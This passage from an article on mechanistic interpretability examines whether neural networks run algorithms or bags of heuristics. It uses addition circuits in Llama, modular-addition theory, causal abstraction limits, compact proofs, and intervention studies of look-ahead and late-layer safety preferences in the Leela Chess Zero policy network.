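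The accounts also lead to different predictions about removing neurons. Removing the neurons for one narrow rule should mainly harm the calculations that match it, whereas removing a whole circle should harm almost all sums in the same way, by making certain wrong answers harder to exclude. Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, one of which responds when the sum is odd and the other when it is even. In problems about months, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as the loss of that circle should cause. In the heuristics study, by contrast, removing the neurons for a rule did more harm to calculations that matched it, for most rules. But a rule such as "the result ends in 5" may correspond to only some of the neurons on a circle, so this finding does not rule out the Clock.

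A more direct test is to change only the angles. The answer should follow the new angles if later layers only read the sum from the circles, but any later neurons that apply rules directly to the two numbers should still support the original answer. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary additions to find the circles, then used the probes in layer 18 to set the angles for a different sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should turn July into June. These changes shifted the answers as predicted in ordinary addition and in problems about months, weekdays and hours, so the circles carry a quantity that later layers use. However, the researchers had to make the new signals ten times as strong as the originals, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation. Neurons that still respond to the original numbers might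 explain this.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison suggests another test, between the Clock and the Pizza. The numbers 36 and 51 lie opposite each other on the circle with period 10, so a model that used the Pizza would get no information from that circle about the last digit of their sum. A model that used the Clock would get as much as for any other sum. One could keep only the period-10 part of both inputs and check whether the model's preference for the right last digit disappears when the numbers differ by 5, 15 or 25.

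## When a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm

In Llama-3.1-8B, individual neurons involved in addition behave like heuristics, while groups of them compute an angle. If both descriptions fit the same neurons, the distinction between heuristics and algorithms may depend on the scale at which researchers look. Circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a circuit must be to compute something, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because a circuit made entirely of narrow local checks can run an exact procedure quickly and in parallel.

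### An exact adder made of local checks

Column addition is slow because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The University of Maryland's *Fast Addition* explains how a circuit can avoid this delay in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1. A column generates a carry if both of its digits are 1, and it passes on an incoming carry if at least one is 1. Both conditions depend only on the digits in that column, so the circuit can check them for all columns at once.

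Lecture notes from Northeastern University give the general formula for the carry into column $i$:

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\left(X_j \wedge Y_j \wedge \bigwedge_{k=j+1}^{i-1}(X_k \vee Y_k)\right),$$

where $X_j$ and $Y_j$ are the two numbers' digits in column $j$, counting from 0 on the right, $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR. In words, a carry enters a column if some column to its right generates one and every column in between passes it on.

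For 5 + 3, or 101 + 011 in binary, three checks determine whether a carry enters column 3. Columns 2 and 1 don't generate one, because each contains a 1 and a 0. Column 0 does, because it contains two 1s, and columns 1 and 2 pass the carry on to column 3, so the answer is 1000, or 8.

If each gate can take any number of inputs, longer numbers need more checks but not a deeper circuit. Numbers up to 300 have at most nine binary digits and need 45 checks, while numbers with 64 binary digits need 2,080.

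Suppose a network contained this circuit, with one neuron for each check. One neuron would be active when both numbers are odd and each of the next two columns contains at least one 1. The others would respond to equally narrow patterns. No neuron would add the numbers or depend on another neuron's check, and a later gate would combine their outputs, whose order wouldn't matter. The circuit would be very close to the definition of a bag of heuristics even though it never makes a mistake.

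Look-ahead could take the same form. A network could look two moves ahead by checking many short lines of play in parallel, with separate neurons for particular pieces and squares. Each neuron, examined alone, would seem to detect only a simple chess pattern. Finding narrow neurons is therefore weak evidence against planning, as it is against an algorithm for addition.

### A program that writes the rules

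A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for nine-digit numbers can't add ten-digit ones. Covering every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length, and the circuits don't need to have anything in common. Each could store the answers for its own length. Such a family can even solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program ever stops, which no single program can do in every case. If we number all programs, circuit $n$ only has to output one fixed answer, the correct yes or no for program $n$. This family exists mathematically, but no program could produce it.

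Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can write out the circuit for any input length. The adders are uniform because one formula covers every column at every length. This suggests that a set of rules in a neural network amounts to an algorithm if a short program generates the rules.

The legal-move patterns in Othello pass this test easily. The following instructions list all 1,036 of them:

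```
for each square on the board:
    for each of the 8 directions:
        for n from 1 to 6:
            if the square n + 1 steps away is on the board:
                list "this square empty, next n theirs, then one mine"
```

A larger board would change only the limits of these loops. A network with one detector for every pattern would in effect run the loops in parallel, with each detector covering only one line. Many of the detectors in Othello-GPT instead respond to several patterns that make the same square legal, so a full description would also have to record which patterns share a neuron.

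The criterion must require a short program, because a program can generate any finite list by printing it. It must also limit how fast the set of rules grows, or it would count a lookup table for addition as an algorithm. Two loops and an addition generate the table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, but the table has 90,601 entries, while the adder has 45 checks. One more binary digit in each number would quadruple the size of a full table but add only ten checks to the adder.

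The criterion also can't prove that a set of rules is only a bag of heuristics. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given list, so a list that looks disorderly may have a short description that nobody has noticed. Modular multiplication looked disorderly until someone arranged the numbers by exponent.

### What eight layers allow in Othello

An exact procedure with a short description may still not fit into a particular network. Replaying an Othello game takes up to 60 steps in sequence, too many for Othello-GPT's eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the network finishes computing the board for move 20 in layer 5. Attention at the next move's position can read that board only from layer 6 onwards, so a board for move 21 based on it would be ready after layer 6. The board for move 22 would be ready after layer 7, leaving no layer in which to update it for move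 23.

The network therefore has to work out each board from information that earlier layers have only partly computed, such as provisional colours. Rules that are probably right suit this situation well when later rules can correct them.

Othello-GPT's architecture also favours rules tied to particular squares. A transformer applies the same neurons to every token, but Othello-GPT's tokens are moves, so a single vector has to hold the whole board. The network therefore needs separate weights to detect the same pattern in different places, and training would have to produce many copies of even a general rule. In the chess network the tokens are squares, so one neuron can detect a pattern anywhere on the board. Rules tied to particular squares would be more surprising there.

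Othello-GPT may thus be close to the best its architecture allows, but this argument doesn't prove it. Column addition also looks sequential, yet a parallel circuit can do it, and an exact circuit for the Othello board might similarly fit into eight layers. Training deeper versions of the network would help settle this. If depth is the obstacle, they should make fewer errors and rely less on rules that misfire.

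### Rules that misfire

Each check in the adder is always right, because a carry always arrives if one column generates it and the columns after it pass it on. The Othello rule for a disc on A4, however, sometimes gets the colours wrong. A short program could generate a version of this rule for every square along the edge, but each version would still be wrong in some games.

The circuit objection is therefore stronger for the part of Othello-GPT that computes legal moves than for the part that computes the colours of pieces. Many of the legal-move neurons almost always detect their patterns correctly, so together they could well be carrying out an exact check in parallel. The colour rule for A4 is approximate, and other parts of the network have to correct its errors. If the other colour rules are similar, that part of the network doesn't implement an exact procedure.

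The network's rare illegal moves are weaker evidence against an exact procedure than the misfiring rule is. A network stores any procedure in approximate numbers, so noise could occasionally change the result even if the procedure is exact.

### Three criteria on small cases

The argument so far uses two criteria for an algorithm: a short description and exactness over the range of inputs it covers. A third common criterion is whether the mechanism also works outside that range. Simple examples show that a mechanism can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

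A network could have 20 rules for sums from 0 to 90. Seven of the rules each respond to a different remainder on division by 7 and raise the score of every answer with that remainder. The other 13 do the same for division by 13. For 7 + 8, one rule raises the scores of 1, 8, 15, 22 and so on, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7. Another raises the scores of 2, 15, 28 and so on, because 15 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 13. 15 is the only answer whose score both rules raise. By the Chinese remainder theorem, each sum from 0 to 90 has a unique pair of remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

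| Mechanism | Short description | Exact over its range | Works on larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all sums of numbers up to 300 | Yes, but it has 90,601 entries | Yes | No |
| 20 remainder rules | Yes | Yes, for sums up to 90 | No |
| Binary adder for nine digits | Yes | Yes, for numbers up to 511 | Only with a new circuit from the same program |
| Column addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
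| "The larger numeral wins", for comparing lengths | Yes | No | Yes, with the same kind of error |

The remainder rules have a short description and are exact within their original range, although each rule alone leaves 7 or 13 possible answers. They fail on larger numbers. For 36 + 59, both remainders are 4, so the rules give 4 instead of 95. But if the task is addition modulo 91, 4 is correct and the rules never fail. Adding 11 rules for division by 11 would extend the range of ordinary sums to 1,000. A failure on larger numbers therefore doesn't show that the mechanism was a bag of heuristics within its original range.

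A short description is not enough to make a rule an algorithm. The rule "the larger numeral wins" is the shortest entry in the table and applies to any two lengths, but it is often wrong.

Requiring an algorithm to be exact is reasonable for addition but not for planning. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and then judges the position by simple patterns is still searching, even though it will miss deeper tactics and so won't always find the best move. A game-playing agent's mistakes could therefore come from a short search or from a bag of heuristics.

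### Remainder rules in trained networks

Networks trained on modular addition seem to learn an approximate version of these remainder rules, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a neuron follows a wave that repeats 11 times between 0 and 66, or once every six numbers. The neuron responds equally to 0, 6 and 12, and it is active for numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 5 when divided by 6.

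With a modulus of 67, the 11 waves no longer line up with the whole numbers. The wave has a height of 1 at 0 and about 0.996 at 6, so the neuron responds almost equally to both. The paper's term for such a set of numbers is an "approximate coset". Neurons with other frequencies pick out different sets, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the sets.

A theorem in the paper gives a number of frequencies that is enough. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies for addition modulo $n$, and

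$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by more than $\delta m$. For a modulus of 113, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four frequencies are enough. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The paper's experiments agree with this slow growth: the number of frequencies that networks learned increased roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

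This is an algorithm by the criterion of description length, because a short program can choose a few frequencies and, for each one, create neurons that respond most strongly at different points. The Clock and the Pizza then count as two implementations of one algorithm, since they differ only in how they compute the signals.

The range rules and modulo rules in Llama3-8B could also be approximate cosets, at different frequencies. This is a conjecture, because the theorem and experiments concern small networks trained only on modular addition.

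### Several perfect explanations of one network

All these criteria assume that we know the rules. In practice, researchers infer them from experiments, and the results may support several incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined a network small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

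There are many ways to compute XOR. One short, exact way is "A or B, but not both", which sounds like a general procedure. Another is "A without B, or B without A", which sounds like a list of two narrow rules.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that were consistent with their activations. The researchers then started with two candidate formulas instead and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' variables under intervention. Both formulas matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

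The problem worsened in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the choice to one. These are toy networks, and the problem may be less severe in language models, though Méloux and colleagues argue that someone would have to show why.

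When an intervention has the effect a hypothesis predicts, the result supports that hypothesis but doesn't rule out every rival. This applies both to claims that a language model uses rules and to claims that a chess network looks ahead, so each claim needs a test against a specific alternative that predicts a different effect. Interventions can still rule out any explanation that predicts the wrong outcome.

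Some of the variety in interpretations is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that even a circuit counts as a perfectly accurate, though not very useful, interpretation of itself. Describing single neurons as heuristics and their group as an algorithm can both be correct, because the two descriptions apply at different levels. The XOR explanations are a harder problem because they conflict at the same level.

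### When any algorithm fits any network

Many tests for whether a network implements an algorithm rely on causal abstraction. On this approach, the network implements the algorithm if its internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on a variable and making the corresponding change in the network lead to the same answer. Sasaki and colleagues applied such a test to comparing quantities, allowing only rotations of the hidden state as maps.

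Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, with arbitrarily complex maps, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. If a hidden state still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from it and then select a state that produces the required answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

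This can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for this task matched the models perfectly even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance during training. In a separate test, the flexible map failed on names that were not in its training data.

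The theorem therefore doesn't undermine tests that allow only linear maps, such as the one by Sasaki and colleagues. But those tests depend on the assumption that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. The choice of variables also affects whether a representation looks linear. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed non-linear until Nanda's team relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours".

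With an unrestricted map, a researcher could match a chess network to a program that searches several moves ahead, and also to a long list of rules, as long as both chose the same moves as the network. Neither match would be evidence of how the network works. Two controls would make a match more convincing. The researcher could repeat the fitting process on a copy of the network with random weights, and could test the original map on positions unlike those used to fit it.

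### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Researchers usually describe a mechanism in words, which makes the length of the description hard to measure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the length of a proof that a particular network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Without any understanding of the network, the only way to prove this is to run it on every input, but a good explanation makes most of those runs unnecessary.

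The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it and copies what it attends to. The table compares three of the proofs, with length measured as the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to check a network.

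| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler sequences takes about four million times less computation than checking all inputs and still gives a strong guarantee. Using the whole explanation takes even less computation, but the guarantee is much weaker because the proof has to assume the worst case for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, those whose explanation matched the network more closely tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

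A proof about an unstructured lookup table could hardly be shorter than the table, while a proof about the binary adder could follow its formula and cover all inputs at once. A proof about a bag of heuristics should fall between these in length, because it would have to check each rule and what happens when rules conflict. For a game-playing agent, the proof would also need a precise claim, such as that the agent finds every forced mate in two moves in a certain class of endgames. Such proofs are a long way off, since the networks that Gross and colleagues studied have only one layer and no MLP neurons.

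However, the lack of a short proof is not evidence for heuristics. Small errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out, but unless a proof shows why they cancel, its error bound has to allow for them adding up. In one of the attempted proofs, this made the guarantee worthless even though the actual error was small. A network that runs a simple algorithm or a genuine search could have the same problem if its weights are noisy enough.

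## Interventions on a chess network: look-ahead and what overrides it

The main question about the policy network of Leela Chess Zero is whether it looks ahead or relies on many learned patterns, including some for when to sacrifice a piece. Three studies have intervened on the same version of this network. They found signs of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but also thousands of puzzles in which the network plays a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

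### A network trained on the output of a search

This version of Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports about 95 million. Each of the 64 squares has its own token, and attention can carry information between any two squares.

To score a move, the network combines the final vectors of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Information about the rest of the board can affect the score only if it reaches one of those two squares first. Researchers can therefore guess where the network keeps information about a particular move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

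The training data came from games that earlier versions of Leela played against themselves, using a search to choose each move. From each position, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$v_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a},$$

where $p_a$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, $v_a$ is the average value of the positions the move led to, and $c$ sets how much weight the second term gets. A move with a high $p_a$ gets early visits, but it keeps getting them only if the resulting positions turn out well. If 600 of 800 visits go to a knight move, the training target for that move is 75%. The policy network has to predict these shares in a single pass.

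The original network receives the seven preceding positions as well as the current one, so Jenner and colleagues would have had to invent a history for every position they altered. Before studying the network, they trained it a little further until it played equally well without a history.

### Puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

The puzzles come from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning move and a listed best line for both sides. The studies count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the solving player's second.

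Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves in the listed line a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

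In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first move gives up a knight, but it is the right move because it leads to checkmate two moves later.

For activation patching, each puzzle needs a second position in which the winning move no longer works. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10% while the small network's log-odds for that move dropped by at most 0.2. The log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the move. From these, they picked the candidate that changed the small network's output least. In the example, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the rook's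 destination.

This selection is meant to screen out simple rules. If both networks have a rule that favours knight moves near the enemy king, that rule should respond similarly to both positions, so patching should have little effect on it.

### Following the rook to h4

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at one layer at a time. In the example, Leela's preference for the knight move depends most on h6 in an early layer, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. The roles of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since the two positions differ at h6 and the network scores the knight move at g6. But h4 matters only for the rook's later move.

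The same sequence appears across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. This is a strict comparison because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was selected for having the largest effect of the 61.

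The information at h4 then has to reach g6. When the researchers patched the attention heads one by one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares, which determine how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The intervention is unusually precise, because the whole network has about 1.5 million such entries.

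Other heads seem to follow the way pieces move. From attention patterns, the researchers identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help work out what it would attack from there. The researchers tested this on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. They cut the connections leading out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that moves there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the winning first move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square, had little effect.

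Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target. Given the first move's target $t_1$, it assigns each square $y$ the probability

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^T U^T V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a square's vector at the chosen layer, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $c$ is a learned constant. The formula compares two squares in the same way as an attention head does. After layer 12 the probe was right 92% of the time, against 15% for a network with random weights.

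### What a sacrifice pattern could explain

The puzzles that survived the filters are ones that a network with 390,000 parameters fails to solve. Leela is more than 200 times as large and could have learned many more patterns, including rare ones. The puzzles it solves may therefore require look-ahead, or only a larger collection of patterns. The same is true of the altered positions, because a pattern that only Leela has learned could also be sensitive to a change that the small network ignores.

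The filters also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves have the same target square from 47% to 83%. The two moves usually share a square because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as on g6 in the example. The effects are strongest in these same-square puzzles.

Leela could produce three of the four results without working through any sequence of moves if it had learned a rule for such sacrifices. The rule would favour a knight move next to the king if a pawn has to capture the knight and a rook can then reach an open line to the king. To apply it, the network would have to find the square the rook would move to, mark it in some way and bring that information to the knight's target square. Patching h4 or cutting the connection from h4 to g6 would then do damage, and a probe could find h4 because it had been marked. The baseline with random weights would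 not reveal such a rule, because it shows only that training put the information there.

The evidence about L12H12 fits this reading best. In puzzles where the first two moves have different targets, zeroing the head's supposed look-ahead entry did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095 entries. Comparing one entry with 4,095 is uneven, but on the full puzzle set zeroing the single entry had done much more damage. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else when the targets differ. Cruz divided the puzzles more finely and found that L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent recaptures and the third move goes elsewhere, especially if that third move gives checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. So the most striking single result in the original study comes from a head that specialises in sacrifices, particularly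 those that lead to mate.

But specialisation does not rule out look-ahead. Calculation is most useful for sacrifices, since they look bad until one considers what follows. Except for L12H12, the effects also have the same general form, though weaker, in puzzles where the first two moves have different targets. The third move's target still matters in those puzzles, which a rule limited to recaptures would not explain.

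The results for the piece-movement heads are the hardest to explain as simple pattern matching. When a puzzle's third move puts a rook on a certain square, the rook isn't there yet in the position the network receives. Yet the network's choice of move depends on the squares a rook would control from there, and much less on those a bishop or knight would control. Any rule that accounts for this has to include the effects of a piece on a square it hasn't reached. Such a rule is a form of look-ahead, because it computes a consequence of a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

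The experiment is limited because the researchers picked the heads by eye, and these heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as registering which squares pieces currently attack. The result also doesn't show that the network represents the moves in order. As with the parallel adder, many narrow checks on short lines of play could run side by side and still amount to look-ahead. It would be more informative to ask whether one mechanism handles many different lines or each type of line needs its own rule.

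### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz's method of sorting puzzles helps answer that question. He labels each puzzle by the squares where its moves land, with a new digit for each new square. The knight sacrifice on g6 is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If the solver sacrifices a piece, sacrifices another on a different square, and then plays on a third, the label is 11223.

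In five-move puzzles, the importance of the fifth move's target depended heavily on the type of line:

| Type of line | What happens after the first sacrifice | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures a second piece, and the fifth move goes elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | The remaining three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved | Barely visible |

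Cruz found the same ordering for the third move in three-move puzzles. L12H12 also seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3 or at moves 3 to 5. He concludes that the network handles its third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. This is evidence that the network doesn't rely on a stored catalogue of fixed sacrifices, which would need separate entries for each depth. It is weaker evidence against a reusable rule that links the square of any sacrifice to the square of the attack that follows. Such a rule could apply twice in one line of play because a transformer uses the same weights on every square. Cruz accepts that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

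The furthest signs of future moves come from about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, each with four moves by the solver and three replies by the opponent. Probes found the target of the seventh move more often than probes of a random network did, but with low accuracy, and Cruz regards seven moves as close to the limit.

Neither study shows how the network takes the opponent's replies into account. A player who looks ahead has to consider them, yet patching the target square of the opponent's second or fourth move had no significant direct effect when it was a separate square. Probes can recover some information about these squares from the network. There are two reasonable explanations for the missing effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. The measure could also miss the effect because it is based on damage to the solver's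 first move, and removing the opponent's best reply from the network's calculation wouldn't make that move look worse.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. In one type of puzzle, the moves of the main line land on squares 1, 2 and 3, and those of the alternative land on 4, 2 and 5. Patching square 5, where the alternative's third move lands, often made the network more likely to choose the main line. Patching square 3, where the main line's third move lands, often made it more likely to choose the alternative.

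The network could produce this effect by comparing the lines or by scoring each one separately. It turns its scores into probabilities that sum to one, so lowering the score of one of two leading moves makes the other more likely. Cruz found that when both lines had the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head carried information back along each line separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network represents two lines at once, but it doesn't show that the network compares them before the final scoring step, as a search would.

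### Solutions that disappear before the output

Even if a network's middle layers show signs of look-ahead, that look-ahead may not affect the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines this with the logit lens. Because Leela rescales its residual stream after every step, the researchers adapted the method by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero but keeping the rescaling. They then passed the result through the normal output step, which gives a full set of move probabilities after each layer.

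They let these intermediate versions play one another, always choosing the most probable move.

| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength hardly improves between layers 5 and 11, then rises steeply. The rise begins at the layer containing L12H12, so look-ahead may contribute to it, but many other things also change in these layers.

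The early preferences look like simple heuristics. In one puzzle that the full network solves with a knight sacrifice, captures lead in the first few layers. The sacrifice first leads in layer 6, but a queen check that just loses the queen overtakes it in layers 9 and 10, and a rook move overtakes it in layer 12. The sacrifice then regains the lead and reaches 88% in the final output.

In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and found them in all six Leela networks they examined. To study them, they applied filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues but kept puzzles with this pattern. They also required the full network to find the rest of the line once given the earlier moves. This left 8,648 puzzles.

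In one of them, the player to move can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table shows the probabilities of some moves.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
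| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The first column gives a reason not to credit look-ahead with every correct answer in a middle layer. The winning move already leads after layer 0, together with two other queen captures that lose badly. A crude preference for captures with check would produce this ranking, and because puzzle solutions are often captures or checks, it will often be right by luck. The change at layer 12 is more informative, because the gap between the winning capture and the losing ones widens. The last two layers then replace the winning capture with quiet queen moves, which lose.

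The researchers repeated the main look-ahead experiments, except the one on piece-movement heads, on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the single entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than the other 4,095 together. In the example above, zeroing it reduced the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

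The researchers also estimated how often look-ahead is present and how often it is needed. They counted it as present if patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. To see whether it was needed, they took the 2,068 of these puzzles in which the winning move still led at layer 13 and cut the entry in L12H12. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in the head. Also cutting the corresponding entry in a second head, L13H3, raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%.

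In more than half of these puzzles, the winning move kept its lead without either connection. Look-ahead information may reach the move's target square by other routes, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. Patterns alone may also have been enough in some puzzles. The sample also has the selection problem, since 87.3% of the 8,648 puzzles involve a sacrifice. The 85.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

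### A preference for safe play

On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the set of 8,648, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one 68.3% of the time. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP layer must have displaced it.

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score features of a position such as king safety and threats. If a move $m$ changes feature $c$ by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives the move probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for that feature is

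$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. The later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened. They found the direction in the residual stream that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed all 64 squares the opposite way at layer 13. The network then found the right line in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the feature, layer and strength on the broader set and removed the puzzles that appeared in both, so the figure doesn't come from tuning on the same positions. On the broader set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved, which raised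 the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%.

One objection is that any push towards aggressive play will help with puzzles, because their solutions are mostly aggressive. One of the study's own results supports this. The same push solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where it can't simply have restored a correct move that an earlier layer had ranked first. The push was also large, at half the average length of the activation vectors.

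Other results also suggest that the late layers suppress solutions. Pushing the network in random directions helped much less. Features that are good at identifying captures, checks and sacrifices tended to work better, but three of the four safety-related features worked better than this tendency would predict. The most useful test was a push at layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles on the broader set, but the winning move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds arose in the final layer. The early push therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late shift away from the winning move, and much less by helping the network find that move.

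The training target does not seem to explain the preference for safe moves. The researchers ran the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, and it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of the visits, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The network probably never saw them, and learned a preference that suits ordinary games. The final layer, which includes this preference, does far more good than harm. The full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the version without that layer, and on solved puzzles the layer nearly always brings the probabilities closer to the search's.

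Leela's estimates of the chances of a win, draw and loss complicate the claim that its middle layers had solved the forgotten puzzles. These estimates come from the same 15 layers as its move choices. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela gave the player to move an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. The estimate rose to 75.6% after the winning move had been played on the board. If the middle layers had established that the move wins, the final estimate did not reflect it. The last layers may have suppressed this information along with the move, since both outputs are computed from the same final state. Or the middle layers may have found a promising sacrifice without establishing that it wins. The experiments on single connections show that information about the third move supports the sacrifice, but they don't show that the network completed the calculation.

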